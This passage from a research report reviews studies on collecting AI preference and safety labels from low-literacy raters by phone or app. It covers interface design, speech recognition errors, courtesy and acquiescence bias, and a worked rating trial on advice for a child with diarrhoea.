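| Finished the task | 0% | 72% | 100% |
| Average time, if finished | – | 5.2 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Average prompts from staff, if finished | – | 4 | 14 |

People who understood the spoken menu were quick, but more than a quarter of all participants never finished. Some thought the recording was a real person and kept saying "What, sir?" All seven people who had used a voice menu before succeeded, compared with six of the eleven who had not, so practice probably helps a lot. People were slow with the drawings partly because they were afraid that pressing a key would break the phone.

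The comparison probably makes the drawings look better than they are, because the people who used them had first watched a video with acted scenes about mobile banking, while the others only heard an explanation. Some of those who failed with the spoken menu had not understood what mobile banking was. But the spoken menu also had an advantage over a real system, because a researcher listened to each caller and chose the next recording, which avoided speech recognition errors.

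A rater learns the task once and then repeats it dozens of times, so a slow first attempt matters less than whether everyone can do the task. This favours an app if raters have or can borrow a smartphone and the screen is very simple. Medhi and colleagues also drew on interviews with 90 people with little schooling in India, Kenya, the Philippines and South Africa. At first, 56 of them could not find their way through menus, and 48 did not realise there was more below the bottom of the screen. All of them could use number keys. A rating screen should therefore have no menus and fit on the display without scrolling.

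If a project uses phone calls, they should be free for the rater. *Sangeet Swara* (Vashistha, Cutrell and colleagues, 2015) describes a service that people in India phoned to record songs, poems and jokes and to vote on other callers' recordings. It received about 25,000 calls in eleven weeks. After about seven weeks the team replaced the free number with an ordinary one, and within four weeks the calls had stopped.

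### Six ways of asking the same ten questions

Maurya's survey of 315 women in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar compared more formats. Completion here means the average share of the ten questions that the women answered.

| Format | How it worked | Mean completion |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | A volunteer read the questions aloud and wrote down the answers | 0.46 |
| Web form | Text on a phone, with an optional button to hear each question | 0.51 |
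| Voice on the web | The phone played each question and highlighted the options; the woman tapped one | 0.68 |
| Voice by phone | A synthetic voice asked and the woman answered aloud | 0.74 |
| Adapted voice by phone | Slower and more respectful, with reassurance and reminders that she could skip questions | 0.83 |
| Fully adapted voice | Also used local dialect, familiar forms of address and sounds such as "hmm" | 0.89 |

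The difference between the two plain voice formats could easily be chance (p = 0.74), so the survey gives little reason to prefer a call to an app. The gap between the web form and the web voice version was larger. Women could listen in both, but the form showed each question as text with optional audio, while the voice version spoke the questions. A rating app should probably rely on speech too, instead of adding a listening button to written text.

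The adapted voice did better than the plain one, even though it included repeated reminders that women could skip questions. Adding dialect and "hmm" made no clear further difference (p = 0.47). A team with a small budget should therefore start with a slower pace, respectful wording and reassurance.

These comparisons are suggestive at best, because Maurya did not randomise the formats and only three or four volunteers used each one. Completion did not differ significantly between volunteers using the same format, which is mildly reassuring, but with 15 women per volunteer the test could miss moderate differences.

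Completion is also no guarantee of valid answers, since a rater who presses "one" every time completes every item.

### Whose voice, and how fast

Human recordings work well for instructions, which stay the same for the whole project. Sangeet Swara had a man from the region record them, speaking slowly and clearly. A synthetic voice is usually better for the model's answers, because a project may have thousands of them and a human reader could easily make one sound more convincing than another. If the text-to-speech software mispronounces a lot of words, the team should pay someone to record a smaller set of answers.

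Local people should choose the voice. In Maurya's survey, each volunteer consulted three community health workers, who picked from five Hindi voices and suggested greetings and forms of address. The team used a different woman's voice in each of the two states, at very different speeds. A rating project could do the same, as long as both answers in a pair are read in the same voice and at the same speed.

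The instructions can be in dialect, but translating the answers into dialect changes what raters are judging. If the finished service will speak standard Hindi, the raters should hear standard Hindi, even if they like it less, because the developer needs to know if they have difficulty following it.

Sangeet Swara suggests that the speaker's sex can affect ratings. Women made 2 of 100 randomly chosen recordings but 20 of the 50 that callers ranked highest. The few women who contributed may have been better singers. But most callers were men, and some recorded compliments to the women and asked for their phone numbers. A rating team could assign male and female voices to raters at random and check whether the preferred answers change. For questions about pregnancy or contraception, letting a woman choose the voice probably matters more than running this test.

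### How long the answers should be

About 100 words per answer is a reasonable starting point. In Roy and colleagues' experiment, English clips of that length lasted 36 seconds on average, so a pair takes a little over a minute to hear. Hindi may be faster or slower, so the team should time its own clips.

Asking the model for a short spoken answer is better than cutting a long one, because cutting can remove the warning at the end, and raters will then blame the model for leaving it out. If the finished service will give long answers, short clips won't show whether people can follow them. The team can test some long answers separately, one at a time, so that raters don't have to remember four minutes of speech before choosing.

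The wording matters as well as the length. Many people in Medhi and colleagues' interviews did not understand banking terms even in their own language, and the researchers later found that the English word "jaundice" was sometimes easier to recognise than the Hindi one. The team should not replace every English word with a formal Hindi one.

### Making people listen, and letting them listen again

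Callers often answer before they have heard the question. Earlier phone services had this problem, so *Karamad* (Randhawa, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), a paid phone service in Pakistan, ignored key presses while a prompt was playing. Karamad is one of the closest precedents for speech-only rating. In six months, 725 people completed 3,939 tasks, such as surveys and translations. Of the 313 who answered a survey about themselves, 40% said they were non-literate and 85% were blind. The study focuses on whether people could use the service and kept using it, so it offers little evidence of how accurate their work was.

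Sangeet Swara, by contrast, let callers vote before a recording ended, and voting skipped the rest of it. About 71% of votes were dislikes. Many recordings may have deserved them, but one caller complained that others pressed any key just to reach the next recording.

For preference labels, the vote keys should stay off until both answers have finished, because a rater who has heard only the first cannot compare them. The instructions need to say that the keys will be off, because someone who already worries about breaking the phone may panic when a key does nothing. Raters should still be able to pause or leave at any time.

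Even if an answer played in full, the rater may not have heard it all, because they may have put the phone down to cook. Replay therefore has to be easy. A rater should be able to replay either answer without repeating the whole trial, and the pay should already cover the time this takes. The software should record which answer the rater replayed, since they may favor it because they heard it last (the recency effect).

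### Comparing two answers or scoring one

Comparing answers needs only a simple reply and directly produces a preference label, but raters have to remember the answers. Scoring one answer at a time takes less memory but requires a scale that all raters understand the same way.

Sangeet Swara let callers vote "like" or "dislike" on songs and ranked the songs using about 140,000 votes. Three researchers then listened to pairs of songs without knowing the ranks. Their majority choice matched the callers' ranking in 9 of 10 pairs of top and bottom songs, but in only 6 of 10 pairs of top and middle songs, which is close to chance. Simple votes can evidently separate good songs from bad, but ten pairs are too few to show how well they separate good from average. Differences in taste could also explain the mismatches.

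The project's 98% accuracy figure comes from a different task. Regular callers used the keypad to say whether a recording was a song, a joke, a poem or something else, and whether the speaker was a man or a woman. The majority answer matched a researcher's for 49 of 50 recordings on each question. Each majority answer was based on at least 33 votes. If callers were right only 70% of the time on a two-way question and made independent mistakes, the majority of 33 votes would still be right more than 99% of the time. The result is good evidence for using many raters, but it doesn't show that individual callers were accurate.

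These callers were also not a low-literacy group. Among the regular callers who answered survey questions, 94% were male, more than half had a degree or were studying for one, and only one described himself as uneducated. Vashistha, Garg and colleagues (2019) later reported that almost no women used services of this kind, so a phone line that low-literacy women are able to use will not necessarily reach them.

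Rows of faces, from frowning to smiling, are a popular alternative to written scales, but a brief search found no test of them with low-literacy adults rating spoken answers. A rater who hears good advice about a dangerous illness may choose the sad face because the news is sad. Glasses of water filled to different levels might avoid this problem, but people could interpret those in unexpected ways too. Medhi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people understood simple drawings better than photographs or icons, but that work was about recognising things rather than rating their quality.

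A team can collect scores without pictures by asking raters aloud whether an answer was good or bad, and then whether it was very good or bad or only a little. Together, the two questions give four levels. To check that raters understand the levels, the team can play one clearly useful answer, one vague answer and one nonsensical answer, and see whether raters score them in that order.

### Keypad, touch or speech

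Studies disagree about whether people with little schooling do better with keys or with speech.

In *A Comparative Study of Speech and Dialed Input Voice Interfaces*, Patel, Agarwal and colleagues (2009) assigned 45 farmers in rural Gujarat to use a farming information line either by keypad or by speaking single words. Most had less than eight years of school. Keypad users completed 74% of their tasks, and speech users completed 61%. When asked whether they had trouble giving input, 81% of keypad users said no, compared with 38% of speech users.

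Sherwani, Palijo and colleagues (2009), in *Speech vs. touch-tone*, found that speech worked better than touch-tone for both low-literate and literate community health workers in Pakistan. Grover, Plauche and colleagues (2009), in *HIV health information access using spoken dialogue systems*, found that people in Botswana with limited literacy preferred the keypad, though they completed about as many tasks with speech.

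Design probably explains much of the disagreement. The Gujarati system recognised 94% of what people said, even though its software was built for American English, but many of the farmers spoke too early or not at all because the prompts never told them to wait for a beep. A bad prompt can spoil keypad input too. Speech software has improved enormously since then, so the keypad's advantage may have shrunk.

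Rating is also simpler than finding an announcement about cotton pests. The rater only has to choose one of three replies, so the keypad's main weakness, long menus, hardly matters. A keypad also lets a woman answer without everyone in the room hearing her choice. But *Real-time Automated Surveys among Low-literate Masses using Voice-based Telephone Services* (Raza, Razaq and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial with teachers in rural Uganda who disliked taking the phone away from their ear to press a key. Cheap earphones would solve this, and Patel and colleagues gave headsets to women who used the keypad at home.

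On a smartphone, two large pictures can replace the numbers. Indian voters already use party symbols to choose between candidates, so the idea is familiar. However, an answer marked with one of those symbols, such as the lotus or the open hand, could gain or lose votes for political reasons. A mango and a bucket would be safer if no local party uses them, and the app should swap which answer gets the mango.

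The best defaults therefore seem to be keypad answers for a call and pictures for an app. Spoken answers are worth offering to people who cannot see the keys well or whose hands are busy, but they add a source of error.

### How a misheard reply becomes a wrong label

When a rater answers aloud, one program turns the sound into text and another decides which option the text means. A mistake in either can reverse the label. Some mistakes are easy to catch. For example, the phone agent that Dalmia and colleagues built checks that a phone number has ten digits and asks again if it does not. But if the software transcribes "two" as "one", this kind of check won't catch the mistake because "one" is also a valid reply.

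The choice of words affects how likely a spoken vote is to be misheard. In Hindi, "two" is *do* and "both" is *dono*, so a rater who says that both answers are equal could end up voting for the second if the line cuts out partway through *dono*. *Barabar* ("equal") is a safer word for a tie.

Random mistakes weaken a measured preference, but mistakes that favor one answer can also create a preference that raters don't have. Suppose two answers are equally good and raters split evenly. If the software records one in ten spoken "twos" as "one" and never makes the reverse mistake, the first answer gets 55% of the votes. A reward model would then learn a score difference of 0.2 between two equally good answers. Playing each answer first for half of the raters cancels this bias on average.

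Errors that vary between groups are harder to fix. Suppose that 80% of women and 80% of men prefer the same answer, but the software reverses one in five of the women's replies because it recognizes their dialect poorly. Only 68% of the women will appear to prefer that answer, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the women were less consistent. Before blaming raters, a team should have people listen to a sample of the recorded replies and compare them with the labels, separately for each sex and dialect.

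The team should test the whole system, not just its parts. In tests by Dalmia and colleagues, one language model got 91% of form fields right with one transcription program but only 59% with another, although the second program worked well with nearly every other model. The best combination reached 93%. The callers were reading prepared replies, whereas real raters will hesitate, change their minds or say "the one about the salt".

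The timing also needs to suit the task. The agent speaks after about 0.6 seconds of silence and repeats the question if the caller says nothing for 3 seconds. Three seconds may be enough to recall a district but not to compare two pieces of medical advice, and a rater who feels hurried may say the first number that comes to mind. Waiting ten seconds before repeating the question would be better.

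The software should read the choice back so the rater can correct it. If the software gets 5 labels in 100 wrong and raters notice four out of five mistakes, only one wrong label remains. The rater should confirm with a key, since software that misheard the choice could also mishear the correction. Playing the first few words of the chosen answer is better than just saying "you chose the second", because it also catches cases where the rater has forgotten which answer came second.

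The best evidence for reading answers back comes from a second experiment by Medhi and colleagues. Thirteen literate health workers and hospital staff reported patients' symptoms using phone forms, coded text messages or a call to a live operator, who repeated each answer. The error rate was 4.2% with forms, 4.5% with text messages and 0.45% (a single mistake) with the operator. But a human operator differs from a form in many ways, so the repetition may explain only part of the difference. Dalmia and colleagues do not provide further evidence, because they marked their agent down for repeating callers' answers, though they do say that a large-scale service would need a way to confirm or correct what it records.

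Mistakes are hard to recover from without such a step. In Patel and colleagues' study, farmers who used speech finished 67% of tasks when the software made no recognition errors and 42% when it made at least one. Harder tasks gave the software more chances to make errors, so the errors probably don't explain the whole difference.

A confirmation step cannot fix a question that people understand in different ways. Raza and colleagues ran an automated keypad survey of people in Pakistan who had taken job training, and staff later phoned some of them to ask the same questions. About 70% of the answers matched. Most of the mismatches came from people who had pressed "no" when asked whether they had received training and then told the caller that they had. Some had not understood the instructions, some thought a relative had answered the first call, and others felt the training had been so bad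 that it did not count. A rater could similarly press "two" because the second answer was kinder, when the team meant to ask which was more useful. Asking raters for a reason is one way to find out how they understood the question.

### Asking for a spoken reason

A rater's reason for choosing an answer can reveal that the label is wrong. If a rater chose the first answer but then praises something that only the second one mentioned, someone should check the record. Reasons also show whether raters are judging the advice, the voice or something else.

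Raters should give their reason after confirming their choice, so that having to explain the choice does not change it. The reason can be short. Sangeet Swara's regular callers spoke an average of 36 words when they answered open questions by phone, which would take about 13 seconds at the pace of Roy and colleagues' clips. Karamad allowed 30 or 60 seconds.

Both the Gujarati and the Ugandan studies found that switching from keys to speech confuses some people. Raters should therefore hear a clear prompt when it is time to talk, and the practice round should include the switch. Samiksha's raters found it tiring to explain every mark, so asking for an explanation on one trial in five, chosen at random, is probably enough. If raters were asked only after surprising choices, they would soon learn which choices avoid extra work.

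### Whether a helper should be present

Many first-time users need help. In the Bangalore test, people who used the drawings needed an average of 14 prompts. Helping someone during a call is harder because the helper hears only one side of it and has to talk over the recording.

A helper who stays for the real trials can also influence the choice, even without meaning to. A sensible compromise is for the helper to teach the task with a few practice pairs and then move out of earshot, or for the rater to wear earphones so that the helper cannot tell which answer is playing. Either way, the helper can still fix a dropped call.

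For a small study, a live operator may be better than any automated system. The operator can follow a script to play the clips, take the reply and repeat it back, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Sixty raters working an hour each would need 60 hours of calls, which would cost little compared with building and testing speech software for a new dialect. Using operators to collect 100,000 labels would be expensive.

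### One complete trial

The following trial is for a keypad phone. The question, in Hindi, is *Mere do saal ke bachche ko kal se dast ho rahe hain. Ghar par kya karoon?* ("My two-year-old has had loose stools since yesterday. What should I do at home?"). Each of the two answers is 100 words long in English. Both mention ORS, the salts that people mix with water to replace lost fluid.

The first answer is:

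> Loose stools are dangerous because they make a child lose water. Buy a one-litre packet of ORS from a medical shop or ask the health worker for one. Mix the whole packet into one litre of clean water. Give half a glass after every loose stool, in small sips. If he vomits, wait ten minutes and start again slowly. Keep feeding him as usual, with rice, dal, banana or breast milk. Take him to the clinic today if he has blood in his stool, cannot drink, is very sleepy or has sunken eyes.

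The second is:

> Please don't worry. Loose stools are common in small children, and most get better in a few days. The most important thing is to keep giving him plenty to drink, because his body is losing water and salt. You can give ORS, rice water, thin dal or coconut water, a little at a time. Give him light food, let him rest, and keep him clean. Wash your hands with soap before you feed him and after you clean him, so that nobody else at home falls ill. If he is not better in two days, take him to a doctor.

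In this example, the rater replays the first answer and then chooses it.

| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The voice introduces the mother and plays her question | 8 |
| First answer | "Here is the first answer", then the clip | 38 |
| Second answer | "Here is the second answer", then the clip | 38 |
| Choice | "Which answer would help this mother more? For the first, press 1. For the second, press 2. If they are equal, press 3. To hear one again, press 0." | 15 |
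| Replay request | The rater presses 0, hears "First or second?" and presses 1 | 7 |
| Replay | The first answer plays again | 36 |
| Reply | The choice prompt repeats; the rater thinks and presses 1 | 20 |
| Confirmation | "You chose the answer that begins: 'Loose stools make a child lose water.' If that is right, press 5. To choose again, press 0." The rater presses 5 | 14 |
| Reason | "Now please speak. After the beep, tell us why you chose it." The rater talks for about 20 seconds | 26 |
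| Close | "Thank you. Here is the next question." | 3 |
| Total | | 205 |

The whole trial takes 3 minutes and 25 seconds. Dropping the replay cuts it to about two and a half minutes, and dropping the spoken reason as well cuts it to about two. A rater could therefore do 17 to 29 trials an hour without breaks. The 36 seconds per clip comes from an experiment in English. The other times are estimates that a pilot should replace. Dalmia and colleagues slowed their Hindi voice to 0.9 times its normal speed, which would add 12 seconds here if the clips last 36 seconds at normal speed.

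Each key has the same meaning throughout, as on Sangeet Swara. 5 confirms the choice because 1 already means the first answer. Each prompt names the action before the key, so people don't have to remember a number while waiting to hear what it does.

The question for raters is which answer would help "this mother", because "better" could mean better spoken, kinder or more complete. Raters may still reasonably disagree. The first answer explains exactly what to do and when to go to the clinic. The second is more comforting and easier to follow for someone who cannot get ORS today, but it leaves out the danger signs. A rater who chooses the second may be accurately showing the developer how she wants a frightened parent to be spoken to, but her choice does not mean that the advice is safe.

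## Answers given to please, and other systematic errors

A rater can hear both answers clearly, press the key she meant to, and still give a label that doesn't reflect her own judgment. She may choose the answer she thinks the staff want (courtesy bias) or say yes whatever the question is (acquiescence). Because these errors push many raters' labels in the same direction, measuring agreement between raters won't reveal them.

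### Two identical videos in Bangalore

*Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) reports the best-known experiment on courtesy bias towards technology. An interviewer showed 200 men, 100 of them rickshaw drivers and 100 students at an elite science institute, the same music video on two identical phones, in random order. She said that one phone used her new video player, then asked which video looked better or whether they looked the same. The interviewer was either an Indian woman from the neighbourhood or a white foreigner, who needed the Indian woman to translate when she spoke to drivers.

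| Interviewer and participants | Chose interviewer's video | Chose other video | Said "same" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, drivers | 35 | 7 | 8 | 5.0 |
| Local, drivers | 19 | 9 | 22 | 2.1 |
| Foreign, students | 25 | 11 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Local, students | 24 | 14 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Everyone | 103 | 41 | 56 | 2.5 |

The two videos were identical, so the right answer was "same". Of the 50 drivers in each group, 22 gave that answer to the local interviewer and only 8 to the foreign one. Yet two drivers picked at random from the foreign interviewer's group would have given the same verdict 53% of the time, compared with 36% in the local interviewer's group. A team that judged its data by agreement would therefore have kept the less accurate set. In that set, 35 drivers chose the interviewer's video and 7 chose the other. A reward model trained on those choices with the Bradley–Terry formula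 would have scored the interviewer's video 1.6 points higher.

In a second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one video visibly blurry and jerky. When the interviewer claimed neither video, 38 of 50 drivers chose the good one and 4 the bad one. When the local interviewer claimed the bad video, 29 chose the good one and 18 the bad one. When the foreign interviewer claimed it, 19 chose the good one and 27 the bad one. Students were harder to sway, but the number choosing the bad video still rose from 1 in 50 to 10 when the foreign interviewer claimed it.

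The evidence that a foreign interviewer makes the bias worse is weaker than the evidence that the bias exists. The difference between the two interviewers' results with drivers could be chance in the first experiment (p = 0.13) and is barely significant in the second (p = 0.049). The study also had only one interviewer of each kind, and drivers who met the foreigner faced two people instead of one. The drivers usually had some high-school education, so the experiment is more about differences in status than in literacy.

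People also gave convincing reasons for their choices. One student told the interviewer that her player had "a better frame rate", and Dell and colleagues think many participants sincerely believed they saw a difference. Asking raters to explain their choices aloud can catch a label that the software recorded wrongly, but probably not this kind of error.

### People respond to who is asking

A brief search found no direct replication of the Bangalore study. The closest experiment it found tested generosity instead of opinions about technology. In *The white-man effect*, Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2015) had people in 60 villages in Sierra Leone decide how much money to give away, sometimes with a white foreigner present. The foreigner's presence raised gifts by 19%, and the gifts no longer predicted people's real-life contributions to public projects. But in villages that had received more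 aid, people gave less when the foreigner was there and were more likely to think the game tested whether they deserved aid. Raters might similarly suspect that a session decides who gets a job or a benefit, and answer accordingly.

A poor reputation can also make people respond less favourably to the organisation behind a study. *Implementer Identity Effects in Program Evaluation* describes an experiment in Bihar, where local non-profits had spent two years promoting pulse crops. Farmers bought fewer seeds when researchers presented the sale as an evaluation of the non-profits than as a study of pulse farming. The programme had a poor reputation, probably because of bad weather. The effect was three to four times as large in the comparison villages as in those that took part, so it also distorted the comparison between them. If a rating project recruits through a clinic, the clinic's reputation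 may similarly raise or lower the ratings.

Even interviewers of similar status can get different answers. When researchers randomly assigned interviewers to people answering a personality questionnaire, the choice of interviewer explained 9% of the variation in answers in Kenya and 3% in Colombia, according to Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019) in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*. In a similar experiment in Uganda, reported in *Be wary of those who ask*, Di Maio and Fiala found that the interviewer explained hardly any of the variation on many questions but more than 30% on political preferences. Interviewers will probably influence raters more when they judge an answer about a politician or a husband's authority than when they compare two answers about crop pests.

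People may answer more honestly when they already know the interviewer. Baseler, Chen and Ginn (2026), in *Familiar Faces, Honest Answers?*, surveyed 836 small-business owners in Kampala and randomly assigned them either an interviewer they had met in an earlier survey or a new one. Those with a familiar interviewer gave fewer socially acceptable answers on sensitive topics, by 0.15 standard deviations. The effect is small and only borderline significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.09). It counts as greater honesty only if people tend to misreport towards the accepted view, which seems likely. Interviewing by phone instead of in person made little difference.

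### Saying yes to everything

*Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one explanation of acquiescence, in which people first accept a statement to understand it and then reconsider whether it is true. Reconsidering takes effort, so someone who is tired or uninterested may stop at the first step and agree.

The most relevant evidence comes from Laajaj and colleagues, who analysed face-to-face surveys of about 95,000 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries. The questionnaires included opposing statements, such as descriptions of an organised and a disorganised person, and some people agreed strongly with both. In the nine countries where the surveys also had a good reading test, people with lower scores were slightly more likely to give contradictory answers. The measure of contradiction ignores the direction of the bias, so it probably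 also counts people who rejected both statements.

This is not a study of low-literacy raters. The samples with reading tests were mostly urban, and a low score doesn't always mean that someone struggles to read a short passage. Education also can't explain all the problems with these questionnaires, because they measured personality no better among people with some higher education. Laajaj told Connecticut Public (2019) that people in countries with less education tend to agree more, but such countries differ in many other ways.

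Most other evidence comes from rich countries. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of European surveys, cites research in which less-educated and older people acquiesced more, and *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* cites similar results from the United States. Nearly all of those people had been to school and many could presumably read well, so we can only guess whether the results apply to a woman who never went to school. The idea that polite cultures produce more agreement on the phone is also a guess. *Computer-Assisted Mobile Phone Interviews in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, a review, presents it as an expectation rather than a finding. Studies comparing phone and face-to-face interviews have produced conflicting results about which leads to more acquiescence, according to *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode*.

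### What a number means on a keypad

PxD, a non-profit, runs a free phone service that gives farming advice in the Indian state of Odisha. Farmers can rate each message after hearing it by pressing a key from 5 ("very useful") to 1 ("not useful"). PxD's *The Order and Designation of the Prompts of a Rating Scale* describes an experiment that randomly assigned nearly 1.1 million rice farmers to one of three versions of the rating prompt.

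| Version | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Usual scale, starting with "5, very useful" | 4.2 |
| Same meanings, starting with "1, not useful" | About 4.1 |
| Meanings reversed, starting with "5, not useful" | 2.8 |

The order in which farmers heard the options hardly mattered. If one farmer in 40 always pressed the first number, that alone would explain the drop of 0.1.

Changing what the numbers meant had a far larger effect. If every farmer had followed the new meanings, the average key pressed would have been 1.8. If nobody had noticed the change, it would have stayed at 4.2. The reported average of 2.8 suggests that about four in ten ratings followed the old meaning. That share would be nearly six in ten if PxD had already converted the keys back to the original scale, which is unclear from its summary. Many of these farmers had probably used the old scale for months, so they may have followed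 it more from habit than confusion. PxD could not tell how many had noticed the change.

A rating project should never change what a key means partway through. Swapping the order in which the two answers are presented is safe, because 1 still means "the first answer". This deals with the recency effect, which depends on the order of the answers, not the keys.

### Husbands, relatives and officials

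A brief search found no experiment that randomly varied whether a husband, relative or official was present while someone answered. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about violence that compare ordinary interviews with private ones, where people hear recorded questions and answer on a device.

Peterman, Dione and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure of Violence against Women and Girls in Senegal*, randomly assigned about 3,400 rural women and girls aged 15 to 35 to a more private or less private method. The share who reported physical or sexual violence by a partner was 39% higher with the more private method, and the share who reported violence by other people was 23% higher. Six of eight earlier studies they reviewed also found significantly more disclosure with more private methods, though often only for some kinds of violence.

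Some of the extra reports may be mistakes. Suppose that 10% of women have experienced something and that 5% of all women press the wrong key, whatever their true answer. The survey will then record 14%, a rise of 40%, because many more women can wrongly press "yes" than "no". Researchers in Liberia and Malawi suspected that these errors explained part of their results. Such errors may have mattered less in Senegal, where the participants were young. A team using private keypads with older raters should include some simple questions with known answers.

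Home can be less private than other places. In *Advancing the Measurement of Violence in and Around Schools*, Smarrelli, Kadzamira and colleagues randomly varied how and where about 6,000 children in Malawi were asked about violence. The Center for Global Development reports that the children disclosed more sexual violence at school than at home, even though the questions were about classmates and school staff, perhaps because their families were listening at home. A room at a women's group might likewise be better than home for a woman rating answers about contraception.

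There is less evidence about officials. Dell and colleagues cite a study in Indonesia in which patients' reluctance to criticise made it hard for government workers to collect useful opinions in health centres. This is another reason not to let the health worker who recruited a rater also collect that rater's opinion of a health chatbot.

### How these errors could affect ratings of AI

Courtesy should distort scores for single answers more than comparisons. A polite rater may call every answer good, but if she doesn't know which of two answers the staff prefer, politeness gives her no reason to choose one over the other. DeepMind asked Sparrow's raters to report when both answers were bad, and a polite rater may not do so. Anonymity may make people blunter, which could partly explain the many dislikes on Sangeet Swara.

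Raters may also defer to a confident machine voice, particularly if they think a computer can't be wrong. This is plausible but largely untested among people with low literacy. A synthetic voice reads a wrong dose as smoothly as a right one, and Broukhim and colleagues' listeners tended to favour the content of better-sounding clips. If raters score answers lower for admitting doubt, the trained model will learn to sound certain. A team could test this by pairing a correct answer with a confidently worded wrong one, adding "I am not sure" to the correct answer for half of the raters, and counting how often each half chooses the wrong one.

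A helper who explains the question can change it. "Which answer would help this mother more?" may become "Which did you like?", which rewards kindness, or "The first one was good, wasn't it?", which invites a yes. The effect on a study can be large even if each helper's influence is modest. Suppose ten helpers each work with 30 raters and explain 9% of the variation, as the interviewers did in Kenya. By a standard formula, the 300 raters then provide about as much information as 83 independent ones:

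300 / (1 + 29 × 0.09) ≈ 83

At 3%, as in Colombia, they are worth about 160. Using more helpers, with fewer raters each, would reduce this loss but not a bias that all the helpers share. Replaying the recorded question is safer than explaining it. Assigning helpers at random lets the team measure how much they influence the answers.

### Correcting for people who always agree

Suppose a team asks raters whether they agree that an answer is safe, and 80% do. It then asks whether they agree that the same answer is unsafe, and 50% do. The figures add up to 130%, so they can't both reflect the raters' opinions.

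A simple model assumes that a share of raters, a, agree with everything, while the rest answer truthfully. If s is the share of the truthful raters who think the answer is safe, then:

a + (1 − a)s = 0.8

a + (1 − a)(1 − s) = 0.5

Adding the two equations gives 1 + a = 1.3, so 30% always agree. Putting that into the first equation gives s = 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%.

The 71% describes only the truthful raters, because the model gives no information about the opinions of raters who always agree. The share of all raters who privately think the answer is safe could be anywhere from 50%, if none of those who always agree think so, to 80%, if all of them do. Reporting 71% for everyone assumes that raters who always agree have the same opinions as the others, which is doubtful if they are older, more tired or more afraid of the staff.

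The model also assumes that nobody disagrees with everything. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills*, a study of Brazilian school students, describes research in which some young people mostly chose the "agree" end of a scale and others mostly chose the "disagree" end. If 10% of raters reject both statements, the same results imply that 40% always agree and that 80% of the remaining half think the answer is safe.

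Honest raters can also agree with both statements. The example answer about loose stools, which suggested rice water and left out the danger signs, might be safe for a slightly ill child and unsafe for a very ill one. If 30% of raters think so, the model will wrongly classify their thoughtful opinion as a habit of saying yes.

Asking the same raters both questions, some time apart, is a partial check. The model predicts these results:

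| Responses | Share of raters |
|---|---|
| Agrees with both | 30% |
| Agrees only that it is safe | 50% |
| Agrees only that it is unsafe | 20% |
| Agrees with neither | 0% |

If many people agree with neither, the model is wrong. If many agree with both, staff can ask a few of them why. Asking each question to a separate group prevents the first from influencing the second, but it requires random assignment and rules out this check. With 100 raters in each group, the estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

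Reversed questions have helped in real surveys, but only partly. Laajaj and colleagues found 17 cases in which a question was negatively correlated with others meant to measure the same trait. After correcting for acquiescence, they found one, but the questionnaires still measured personality poorly. The simple model above also can't identify which individuals gave a false yes, so a team should use it to adjust group percentages, not to change individual labels.

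Asking "Would following this advice be safe or dangerous?" is better because it avoids the problem: a rater can't answer it with "yes". If a team uses reversed statements, "dangerous" is better than "not safe", because a listener can easily miss the "not".

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Hiding the source of the answers has the strongest support. In Bangalore, removing a few words about the interviewer's own player was enough for drivers to choose the good video by 38 to 4. Staff should not know which model wrote which answer, so they can't hint at it. They should also tell raters that they made neither answer and don't mind which one wins. Consent can still be honest, since a rater can know that a company is improving its program without knowing which answer the company hopes she will choose.

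Replaying some pairs with the answers swapped, as Pariksha did, can identify raters who favour a position, but not those whose bias is tied to the answer itself. Dell and colleagues randomised the order of the videos and still got a ratio of five to one. Similarly, a rater who always prefers the more confident answer will look consistent when the answers are swapped.

Good evidence supports privacy for questions about violence, but there is less reason to think it matters for questions about seeds. Earphones and a keypad are a cheap way to give raters some privacy, as long as they have practised enough not to press the wrong key.

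Offering raters an "I don't know" option makes sense, but a brief search found no test of it with low-literacy raters, and the option alone is probably not enough. Every driver in Bangalore had the option to say that the videos looked the same, but only 16% did so with the foreign interviewer, compared with 44% with the local one. One participant gave an honest opinion and then added, "please don't be cross with me if it wasn't the right one". Raters may need to practise on a pair that nobody could judge, hear staff accept "I don't know" without asking again, and receive the same pay for that answer as for any other.

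"I don't know" also needs a separate key from the one for a tie. A tie trains the reward model to score two answers about equally, but "I don't know" provides no information about either answer and should stay out of training. The team should still count these responses by topic and by rater, because a cluster of them may mean that the answers use words people don't understand.

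## Asking for safety labels

Raters may prefer an answer that could be dangerous, like the gentle one about loose stools that left out the danger signs, so a team that wants to know whether an answer is safe has to ask separately. The team also has to define "safe", because people use it to mean free of offensive content, dangerous advice or factual errors, and a rater who can judge one of these may be unable to judge another.

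| Problem | What a lay rater can know | What needs someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Offence and abuse | Whether the words would insult or frighten people where she lives | Coded abuse of a group she doesn't belong to |
| Advice that is dangerous in the listener's circumstances | What she would do after hearing it, and what water, money, transport and privacy she has | What that action would do to a patient, a crop or a court case |
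| Factual error | Whether the answer contradicts what she has seen for herself | Doses, laws, interest rates and most other facts |

### What a listener can judge

If a team asks only "Is this answer safe?" and a rater says no, the developer can't tell whether to change the tone, the advice or a fact.

Advice can be dangerous even when every sentence in it is true. The first answer about loose stools told the mother to mix a whole packet of ORS into one litre of water. A doctor would find nothing wrong with that. But a family with no way to measure a litre might tip the packet into a glass, making the drink salty enough to harm a small child. Someone who knows such kitchens is more likely than the doctor to notice the problem.

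In the Samiksha pilot, Hamna and colleagues asked workers only to judge from general knowledge whether an answer seemed trustworthy and correct. Workers found even this hard, though they felt confident judging clarity and relevance. Many had been to university, so low literacy was not the reason. Hamna and colleagues conclude that accuracy and safety need a separate set of questions for experts.

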